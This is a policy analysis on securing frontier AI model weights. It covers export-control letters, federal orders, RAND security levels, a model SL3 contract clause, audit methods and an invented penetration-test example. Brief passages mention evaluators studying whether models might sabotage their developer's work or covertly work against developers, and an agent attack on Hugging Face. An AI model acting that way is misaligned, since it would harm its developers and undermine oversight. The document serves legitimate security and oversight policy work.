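The new rule's approach to missing information would still be useful in a security condition. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter should keep records of the checks a data centre makes on its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. A government could treat a developer's vague answer about security the same way, putting the licence on hold until the developer gives a better one.

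The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

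Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, writing in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The phrase is no more precise than OpenAI's claim to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Other developers cannot tell from the letter what standard, if any, they would have to meet.

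It is also unclear how far export law applies to a model that customers use over the internet. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that lawmakers designed export controls for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, whereas the weights of models like Anthropic's stay in the United States. The November rule raises a similar doubt. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to say that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and supported a bill to extend its authority. A developer might therefore challenge a security condition that rested only on export law, at least for weights that never leave the country.

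### Federal orders and defence contracts

No 2026 federal order on frontier AI appears to require developers to protect their model weights to a set level. An executive order of 2 June created a framework for frontier models that Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as voluntary. The framework asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Semafor reports that the White House does not plan to publish the details of how it will assess models' cybersecurity risks, a decision that safety advocates have criticised. The tests concern what a model could do to other people's computers, so even if they are good, a model can pass them while its weights are stored on a poorly secured server.

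A further order, on 29 September, mostly changed the government's term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that it puts no obligations on companies. The accord that six technology companies signed the same day is also voluntary, though the firm notes that such commitments can influence what courts and regulators later consider reasonable conduct. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor is to monitor "model safety", and the published milestones do not mention theft of weights. An official could still ask whether the auditor will look at weight security.

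Defence contracts are a more likely source of binding terms. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must address risks including theft and insider threats, and the department is supposed to write it into its procurement rules. The framework can build on existing schemes such as the certification programme for defence contractors.

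A contract's security terms may cover only the system that the supplier delivers. If a developer installs a model on a secure military network and keeps another copy of the weights on its research servers, a thief will target the research servers. A useful term would have to cover every copy.

The Pentagon has also tried to exclude a supplier outright. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and that a judge threw out the directive after the company challenged it. A department would probably have a stronger case for dropping a supplier over security if the supplier had broken a written condition.

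### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to organise security rules for AI developers. The three ratings in the table are theirs and run from low to high. A high rating for "light burden" means the approach costs industry little.

| Model | Who runs it | How it checks | What happens to a developer that falls short | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Light burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
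| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a law passed by Congress | Inspections, quarterly risk reports, government penetration tests, whistleblowers | Repair plan, rising penalties, suspension of operations, publicity | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Outside assessor, regular scans, incident reports | Repair plan, loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
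| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other parties | Outside assessor, regular scans, incident reports | Repair plan, loss of certificate, publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common check | Nothing formal | Low | Low | High |

Under the last model, the government would still help write standards, share intelligence about attackers, and give developers more access to its penetration testers and staff vetting. This could greatly help a company that wants good security and cannot vet its employees as an intelligence agency would, but it would not help an official dealing with a company that does not want good security.

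On the ratings alone, there is little reason to choose self-regulation over industry certification, which scores better on security and compliance and the same on burden. The burden scale is probably too coarse, because Mitch and colleagues also write that self-regulation imposes no burden, whereas certification involves audits. Industry certification also has a weakness, because members who can leave the scheme at any time will tend to write requirements they already meet.

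Of the four models, only mandatory standards would apply to a dangerous developer that sells nothing to the government and does not care about a certificate. Mitch and colleagues advise officials to choose a model according to how much harm they expect from AI, and consider strict rules justified if the harm could be catastrophic. An official who is unsure could start with federal purchasing, which requires no new law, and write the conditions so that Congress could later apply them to all developers.

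### The case for requiring a level in advance

Advocates of mandatory security levels want the condition to apply before training, because thieves can take a model's weights before its release. Belfield proposed that regulators eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. The developer would submit details of its security and say what it expected the model to be able to do. If regulators were not satisfied that the risk was low enough, he wrote, "these training runs should not be run".

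Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists, so a rule that applies before then needs a proxy for capability. Belfield uses computing power, which a company has to plan for and a regulator can estimate in advance. He would enforce the rule by preventing companies that reject oversight from accumulating enough chips to break it.

Nevo gives two reasons why the market will not produce enough security. First, a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, this would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime. Second, developers fear falling behind, and this fear already makes their commitments conditional on their rivals' commitments.

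The argument from time is even stronger for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. If American security came to depend tomorrow on keeping AI systems safe from hostile states, Nevo writes, "we’d still be years away from being able to do so". He expects a full-scale SL5 data centre to cost tens of billions of dollars and need government involvement. Officials who waited for proof that a model was dangerous enough to need SL5 would have no data centre secure enough to hold it.

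Requiring SL5 now would amount to a ban on training, because nobody can meet it. Nevo asks for the means to reach SL5 quickly if it proves necessary, including small pilot facilities that could house a model whose importance became clear only after training. He leaves open whether companies should have to use them. An enforceable SL3 requirement combined with public money for SL5 would fit both his argument and Belfield's.

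### Objections

Strict security can slow research because it restricts who can access the weights and how fast data can move, and because engineers lose time to approvals. Mitch and colleagues also warn that harsh rules could shut out small firms and weaken American competitiveness. The worry about small firms is easier to answer, because a threshold set in computing power would exempt them. Belfield expected only five to ten companies to be affected, each with one or two training runs a year above the threshold.

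Tight security slows work at large companies, but theft can also reduce a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and its next project would take 12 months. Tight security makes the work 10% slower, so the project takes about 13.3 months and the lead shrinks to about 4.7. If a theft would wipe out the lead, and security cuts the chance of one from 50% to 10%, the expected lead is about 4.2 months with the security and three months without it. But if the chance of theft without the security were below 30%, the expected lead would be longer without it. People who disagree about mandatory security levels often disagree about that probability, which outsiders have little evidence to estimate.

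One objection to domestic security rules is that they do not bind foreign rivals. A domestic law would at least stop American developers from citing each other as a reason to lower their protections. For other countries, Belfield suggested allowing advanced chips only into states whose regulation an international agency has certified, but he thought such institutions might take years or decades to build. Until they exist, the objection is strongest when a rival is already as advanced as the developer. Stolen weights would then help the rival little, so the security measures would slow the developer down while protecting hardly any lead.

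Published models also weaken the case, because if anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best one, a thief gains only a few months. This is a good argument against guarding last year's abilities, but it is weaker for new ones. A group that stole each new model as it appeared would stay ahead of what was freely available, and a few months may be long enough to use a model that finds unknown software flaws. A threshold should therefore rise as published models improve, and the threshold in the 2025 rule was adjustable.

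The 2025 rule also exempted weights that a developer chose to publish. A company would have broken the rule by storing its weights carelessly abroad, but not by releasing the same weights to everyone. Officials could argue that publication is a separate decision with its own benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model. But if they think a model is too dangerous for thieves to have, they still need to explain why its developer may publish it.

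Distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability without touching its weights, by training its own system on the model's answers to a great many questions. Nevo lists it among the ways to attack AI systems, separately from extraction, which aims to reconstruct the model itself. The 2025 rule required operators to secure interfaces against extraction but did not mention distillation. A developer can watch for accounts that ask suspicious numbers of questions and close them, so distillation is a reason to add such monitoring to a licence condition. The weights still need protection, because someone who steals them can use the model without an account.

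A rule that covered only weights might also push spies towards research staff and the training methods they know. The 2025 rule put proprietary training techniques in the same top security category as weights. Officials would have to decide which level of RAND's separate scale for protecting insights to require, because some researchers would resign rather than accept its strictest measures.

### Turning "aligned with SL3" into a condition

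A usable condition must specify what it covers, which attackers the developer's security should stop, which measures are required, how the developer proves it has taken them, when the condition applies, what counts as a breach and what follows from one. The clause below assumes that a ministry signs a contract with a developer on 1 January 2027. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Wording |
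|---|---|
| Scope | The clause covers the weights of every unpublished model that the developer has trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including partly trained versions. It covers every copy at every site, including sites that other companies run. |
| Attacker | The protections must stop ten experienced professionals who have several months and $1 million. They must also stop any single employee, contractor or AI agent, whatever access that person or agent has. |
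| Controls | The developer must operate all 262 controls in RAND's SL3 list of 25 August 2026, and may replace one only with the ministry's written consent. Apart from answers to users, all connections out of the weight servers must together be too slow to copy a covered model in six months. |
| Evidence | Each year an assessor approved by the ministry must inspect the controls, try to copy the weights, and send its full report to the ministry and the developer on the same day. The developer's head of security must sign a list of any controls not in operation. |
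| Date | From 1 February 2027, nobody may be able to copy the weights without a second person's approval. All the controls must operate by 31 December 2027. The developer must report any later failure within three working days. |
| Breach | The developer breaches the clause if one person can copy the weights alone, if a control stays out of operation beyond the repair period, or if a report is false or late. |
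| Consequence | The developer has 30 days to repair a failure that it reports itself. After that, it must remove the weights from the affected site and may not begin training a larger model until the ministry confirms the repair. For a knowingly false report, the ministry may end the contract and reclaim its payments. |

Defining the scope by computing power avoids disputes about what a model can do. The words "every copy" cover copies on forgotten servers and in rented data centres. By citing a dated version of RAND's list, the ministry avoids a dispute if RAND revises it. A clause that said only "FedRAMP High" would already have this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes a major overhaul of the programme, in which "authorizations" became "certifications".

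The clause describes an attacker in order to set how hard the assessor should try to get the weights out. It does not make the prediction that ten professionals would fail a ground for punishment, because an official cannot observe whether they would. If the assessor gets the weights out within those limits, the developer has to fix the failure, even if all 262 controls are working. A theft is not in itself a breach either, so the developer does not put itself in breach by finding one.

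Suppose the assessor reports in January 2028 that seven controls are not operating at a data centre the developer rents, and that an administrator there could copy a model without a second approval. Under the old wording, the developer could answer that it was still broadly aligned with SL3, and the official would need an expert to dispute this. Under the clause, the administrator's access is a breach. Because the developer did not report it, it gets no repair period and must remove the weights from that site, which immediately makes theft harder.

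The developer may object to the cost, which smaller changes could reduce. The ministry could accept fewer controls at first if the developer names the ones it lacks and second approval is not among them. The ministry should be much less willing to give up the assessor's direct report, because a developer that receives the findings first can delay or soften them.

A ministry that signs this clause at SL3 accepts, for now, the risk that a capable foreign state will steal the weights. It should probably not use the developer's model for any work that would be compromised if that state had a copy. A developer that sells nothing to the ministry can ignore the clause unless a legislature makes it law.

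## What an independent assessment would have to test

The ministry's clause needs an assessor who will inspect the controls and try to copy the weights. These are two of at least six methods an assessor can use, and each tests something different about a developer's security.

### What each method can prove

| Method | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The developer has a coherent plan for the right systems and attackers | Whether anyone follows the plan |
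| Control audit | The stated controls exist, and they worked in the cases the auditor checked | Whether they would stop a thief together |
| Penetration test | These testers, with this much time and money, could not reach the weights | Whether stronger or luckier attackers could |
| Personnel and facility inspection | Doors, guards, vetting and working habits matched the documents during the visit | What happens on other days |
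| Hardware-based proof | A particular machine is running approved code | Whether the approved code is safe, and whether another copy of the weights exists |
| Continuous monitoring | Chosen conditions, such as a cap on outgoing data, still hold | Anything that the monitoring does not cover |

Document review is the cheapest method, and it can end an assessment early. If a developer cannot list every place it stores its model weights, nobody can confirm that every copy is secure.

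In a control audit, the assessor usually checks a sample. If 50 randomly chosen requests for access to weights all show a second person's approval, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the recorded requests lacked that approval. But an engineer who copied the weights through a backup system would not have made a request, so the records would not include the theft. The assessor therefore also needs a list of every account and connection that can read the weight files, so she can look for any that bypass the approval system.

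A successful penetration test proves that a route in exists, but a failed one proves much less. RAND's goal for SL3 is that an attack would probably fail, which might mean more than half the time. If defences let half of all attacks through, a single attempt would still fail half the time, but five independent attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time. An official who wanted that much confidence would need about five full-strength tests. At the top of RAND's budget for each class of attacker, five tests would cost $5 million for SL3, $50 million for SL4 and $5 billion for SL5.

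Testers can save money if the developer gives them an ordinary employee's laptop, or the account of an engineer with access to model weights, and they see how far they get from there. This also tests the defences against insiders. But testers cannot lawfully blackmail anyone, and few companies would let them try bribery, which RAND's experts thought would often work for a criminal syndicate. For those routes, the assessor has to rely on controls that prevent an attack from succeeding with the help of only one corrupt employee.

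Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied how countries could check each other's AI projects. They argue that physical access, such as visits to data centres, can often stand in for technical proofs that do not exist yet. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim.

Interviews only work if staff feel free to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an assessor should get written protection for engineers before interviewing any of them.

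The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves accreditation to the developer's own security chief or site manager, so a developer could announce an "accredited SL5 facility" based on a self-assessment. An official should ask for an outside assessor's signature as well.

Hardware-based proof of what code a machine has loaded relies on a secret key stored inside a chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs it with the key. The assessor compares this fingerprint with that of code she has already reviewed. Anyone who extracts the key can forge the signature, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Thiergart and colleagues describe another weakness, in which an intruder gets data out by combining several individually authorised operations. Current chips cannot prevent this.

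Monitoring keeps the other results from going out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking more often the things that change faster. An assessor might examine a developer's overall security in depth once or twice a year, review it again after a serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. For model weights, the software could track the number of copies, the accounts that can read them, and the total amount of data leaving the servers.

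### Why a commercial certificate does not establish a RAND level

Anthropic holds two common security certificates, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accounting firm checks whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year. For ISO 27001, a certifying body checks whether the company has a sound process for identifying and managing its information risks.

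Neither certificate requires the auditor to consider a particular attacker, so neither can establish a RAND level. The company also has a large say in which systems the audit covers. A developer could get a certificate for its chat service while leaving out its training computers, which would interest a thief more. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can have strong security for its product and weak security for its secrets.

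If the certificate does cover the weight servers, the auditor might confirm that managers review access rights every quarter and that staff keep logs. Both are useful, but a criminal who has taken over an engineer's account can steal the weights between reviews. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid standards may tick the boxes and assume they are secure.

These certificates are still evidence of basic discipline, and an assessor can reuse some of the auditor's work. If a large developer had no certificate at all, that would be a reason to look closer.

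### Testing claims about state attackers

A private firm can imitate a criminal syndicate fairly well, since a large security company can provide ten experienced professionals and $1 million. Imitating a state is much harder, because RAND's OC4 attacker has ten times the budget and can also do things that would be crimes for a private firm, such as tapping telephone lines in its own country.

Besides having more money, government testers can get legal authority that a private firm cannot, and they may know from intelligence work which methods and undisclosed software flaws foreign services use. Brundage and colleagues think the most demanding audits probably require government involvement, partly because the auditors would need national security information.

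A government agency that tests developers' security may find an unknown flaw in widely used software and want to keep it for spying instead of telling the developer. Developers may also hesitate to show an intelligence service how to get at their most valuable asset. A law could reduce both problems by requiring the testers to report every flaw to the developer and by placing them in an agency that does no spying.

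Even an excellent government test could not show that a system meets SL5. Imitating the attacks that SL5 is meant to withstand would take up to 1,000 specialists and several years, and by then the developer would have replaced both the model and the computers. Officials would have to rely mostly on design features that they can check, such as keeping the model weights on a network with no outside connection and limiting the rate of outgoing data so that stealing the weights would take too long.

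### The AI Assurance Levels

Audits can combine these methods at very different depths. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost and readiness estimates date from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could find | What they could miss | Ready? |
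|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal safety and security documents, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Negligence, failures of basic security controls | Problems in systems they did not sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
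| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model from the inside, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice visits, for several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

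An assurance level measures how confident the auditor is, not how good the security is, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's security is poor. AAL-3 is unrelated to RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3, so an official who sees a "3" in a press release needs to know which scale it belongs to.

Much of the access at the lower levels would help an auditor test a model's behaviour, but questioning a model does not reveal whether its weights are easy to copy. For weight security, an AAL-1 audit therefore amounts to reading documents and interviewing a few people. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors could be expected to notice failing controls. Even there, the proposal does not list an attempt to steal the weights among its methods, so an official would have to ask for one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor see the results of any separate security tests.

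Brundage and colleagues rate the best reviews of the time as AAL-1. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report, on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, as one of the first. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

### What outsiders examine now

Outside evaluators have since gained deeper access, at least at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings,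 but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

This arrangement is probably closest to AAL-2, since METR has deep access but cannot examine everything. It does not clearly cover weight security. METR may report on Anthropic's "practices", so its staff could ask who can copy a model, but they specialise in the behaviour of AI systems, and Anthropic has not announced an attempted theft.

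Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower tasks. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. In at least one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, that chapter includes the passage on the security of model weights. If the August report has the same layout, the outside reviewer assigned to that passage may be SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. Accenture's work for Anthropic covers evaluations and adversarial testing of models.

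In 2025 Anthropic had a better plan for auditing its security, at least on paper. Its ASL-3 standard called for outsiders to validate its threat analysis, for renowned experts to try to break in from time to time, and for an audit of a sample of the controls. The findings were to go to management. An official who wants evidence quickly could ask for any existing reports, since that would require no new testing.

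OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these tasks covers the protection of model weights. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

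Outsiders also examined the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published reports in August. METR's report covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It is useful evidence about OpenAI's monitoring, but not about whether a person could have stolen a model.

The White House accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The companies promise controls that monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" in areas such as cybersecurity, and an internal team to check that the controls work. The outside auditor assesses the same controls, and a board committee receives the reports. "Cybersecurity" here refers to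 what a model might do to others, so a company could keep every promise without giving the auditor access to the servers that store its model weights.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the government has not appointed a common auditor. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could still add protection against theft of model weights to what auditors test.

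State law may eventually do more, since Illinois will require audits from 2028 and California is to have a register of auditors. A register can help officials find a qualified assessor, but it doesn't determine what the assessor tests. An Illinois audit would be useful here only if it covers model weights. If auditors only check whether a developer follows its own published framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. A legislature could avoid this by requiring auditors to test access to the weights, whatever the developer has promised in its framework.

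Outside evaluations can cover weight security, so leaving it out is a choice. RUSI (2026), a British defence research institute, includes a model's "security posture" among the things a third party may assess.

### Finding and paying an assessor

An assessor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but the assessor may still hope for more work next year. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they assess, and want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, the usual warning threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. A specialist firm would struggle to stay below that with only a few frontier developers to audit.

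A levy would make assessors less dependent on the developers they assess. Developers above a threshold could pay into a fund, and a public body could choose the assessors and pay them from it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such alternatives, and for AAL-3 they would require funding from someone other than the developer. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

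Somebody also has to check the assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this issue about the White House accord. Her company sells AI assurance, however, and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The payment card scanners that missed known flaws are a good argument for such a body.

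Finding qualified assessors would be harder than paying for the audits. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost about 1.3% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. But if ten developers each needed five assessors for four months a year, the work would occupy about 17 people full time, all of whom would have to understand both AI infrastructure and determined attackers. Many people with this knowledge work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on narrow technical parts of an audit if someone independent leads it.

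A shortage of assessors can undermine the rules. When the US government's approval scheme for cloud services fell behind, some federal agencies used unapproved services, according to Mitch and colleagues. If a rule required an audit before every training run and developers had to wait a year for an assessor, some might likewise train without one.

Weight security is probably easier to staff than other parts of AI auditing. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. That problem is less severe for weights, which are large files on servers. Companies have hired testers to break into servers for decades, and those testers would need to learn only what is new.

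### A confidential report and a public verdict

Some details of a developer's security would help attackers, such as a list of missing controls and the buildings that lack them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for showing evaluators material that it withholds from the public.

Some parts of a report do not need to be secret, because a thief learns little from the date of a test, the class of attacker it imitated, the number of sites it covered or whether the testers succeeded. Secrecy also protects mainly against weaker attackers, since a capable intelligence service may find the missing security controls itself.

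Officials can therefore have the assessor send the full report to the regulator and the developer's board and publish only a short verdict, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The assessor's independence then matters more, because the public has to trust the verdict. The assessor should be free to say publicly that a redaction is unjustified, as METR can. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the assessor should treat the refusal as evidence against the developer, as financial auditors do.

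Failing verdicts need more care, because publishing them would attract thieves to the company. The regulator could receive the verdict at once and publish it after a fixed repair period of, say, 90 days. A developer should not be able to extend the period by repairing slowly, or the public would never hear about the worst cases.

The full reports would also be worth stealing, because a government office that kept one for every developer would hold a list of the industry's weak points. Officials could read the most sensitive pages at the developer's premises or keep them on an isolated network. The law would have to exempt the reports from public records requests.

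### One assessment of an SL3 claim

Suppose a developer tells a ministry on 1 March 2027, "We meet SL3." The following example of how an assessor might test that claim is invented, except for RAND's 262 controls and 31 attack vectors.

The assessor and the developer first agree on a definite version of the claim, which has two parts. The developer operates all 262 controls for the weights of its four unpublished models, and ten professionals with $1 million, or any single insider, would probably fail to copy those weights. The developer's register lists nine places that store them. The assessor compares the register with network records and cloud bills and finds a tenth, a rented data centre that holds a backup from an abandoned experiment. The developer deletes the backup that week, which makes the weights safer before any testing begins.

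The control audit takes six weeks. The assessor finds 241 controls working, 13 working in part and eight missing. She then sorts the 21 problems by attack vector, because a missing control matters most where nothing else blocks the same route. All but two of the gaps have some other protection behind them, and both exceptions concern technicians at a rented data centre.

For the penetration test, the developer places a dummy file of random numbers beside the real weights, with the same size and protections, so the testers can try to steal it without touching a real model. One team starts from the internet, another from an ordinary employee's laptop and a third from the account of an engineer with access to weights. A fourth works as a technician in the rented data centre. Only a few people at the developer know about the test, because staff who expected an attack would watch more closely.

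After 12 weeks, the internet and laptop teams have failed. The technician has reached a locked server cabinet and set off an alarm. But the engineer's team has copied the whole dummy file in four days, without anyone noticing, through a diagnostic tool that the developer had exempted from its cap on outgoing data.

One person acting alone could have taken the weights, which SL3 is meant to prevent, so the claim is false even though 241 of the 262 controls work and three of the four teams failed. The assessor sends her finding to the ministry and the developer on the same day. The developer may correct factual errors but not change the conclusion.

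The developer removes the exemption within a day and spends six weeks on the remaining controls. The engineer's team then spends three more weeks looking for another way out and finds none. On 1 October the ministry publishes a verdict: "In tests ending in September 2027, an outside firm imitating a criminal group and a single insider could not copy the developer's unpublished weights. All 262 controls on RAND's August 2026 list were operating." The ministry leaves out the words "meets SL3" because one round of failed attempts cannot show that the next attack would probably fail.

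The verdict expires on 30 September 2028. It lapses earlier if the developer stores weights at a new site, adds a way to read them, changes who can approve access or suffers a theft. It also needs review if the developer trains a much more capable model, which may attract stronger attackers. Software that counts copies of the weights and monitors outgoing data alerts the assessor to some of these changes, and the developer must report the rest within three days.

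The whole process took seven months. An official who needed protection sooner could have ordered the insider-access tests first, since they revealed the worst fault in four days.

### The least evidence for each government action

How much evidence an official needs depends on the harm a mistake would do. If restricting a developer with good security does three times as much harm as failing to restrict one with bad security, the official should restrict a developer only when the chance that its security is bad is above 75%. Asking a developer an unnecessary question does almost no harm, so an official needs almost no evidence to ask one.

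| Government action | Least evidence that would support it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a developer about its security | None beyond the fact that it trains frontier models; a vague claim helps to choose the questions | A needless question costs little |
| Order an outside assessment | An unclear answer, an admission, an incident, or a model above a set threshold | An assessment costs money and time, but little if the developer is secure |
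| Order the repair of a specific fault | A specific admission, an audit finding or one successful test | The fault is definite, and repairing it helps even if the assessor overstated it |
| Grant a licence or contract that requires SL3 | A control audit and penetration tests from outside and inside, less than a year old, by an assessor the developer did not choose | A wrong approval leaves the weights exposed while officials believe they are safe |
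| Stop further training, or order weights off a site | A demonstrated way to copy the weights that the developer has not closed in the time allowed | The action is costly, but it limits what a thief could take |
| Ban release or foreign access because of weak security | Evidence that release would itself expose the weights, for example by putting copies on badly protected sites | Otherwise the ban leaves the weights as easy to steal as before |
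| Punish a false statement | A specific, dated statement, and records that show it was false; proof of knowledge or negligence where the law requires it | Nobody can prove a vague statement false |
| Treat weights as safe from a leading state's routine operations | Government penetration tests, inspection of every site, and deep access for the assessors over a long period | Private testers cannot imitate a state, and a mistake may stay hidden for years |

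A developer's claim alone supports only the mildest action in the table. In the earlier example with 1,000 invented developers, one that claimed SL3 still had a 60% chance of falling short, below the 75% needed for a restriction. The chance was above that threshold for a developer that made the claim and then failed an outside test (93%) and for one that admitted its weakness (95%). After an admission, however, the official should order a repair first, so as not to discourage candour.

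An official needs more evidence to approve a developer than to order it to repair a fault. A single successful test break-in proves that a thief has a route in, which is enough to order a repair. Because a thief needs only one route, approval requires reason to think that no site has one. That takes several methods and an assessor who has looked for copies the developer forgot.

Stopping further training is the hardest order to justify. It does not protect the weights that already exist, and the developer loses some of its lead over rivals who may be no more secure. It makes sense when the next model would be much more dangerous if stolen and the developer has had a fair chance to close the route a thief could use. Moving the existing weights to a safer site is usually the better order to give first, since it reduces the risk within days.

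No developer has published evidence that would support the last row.
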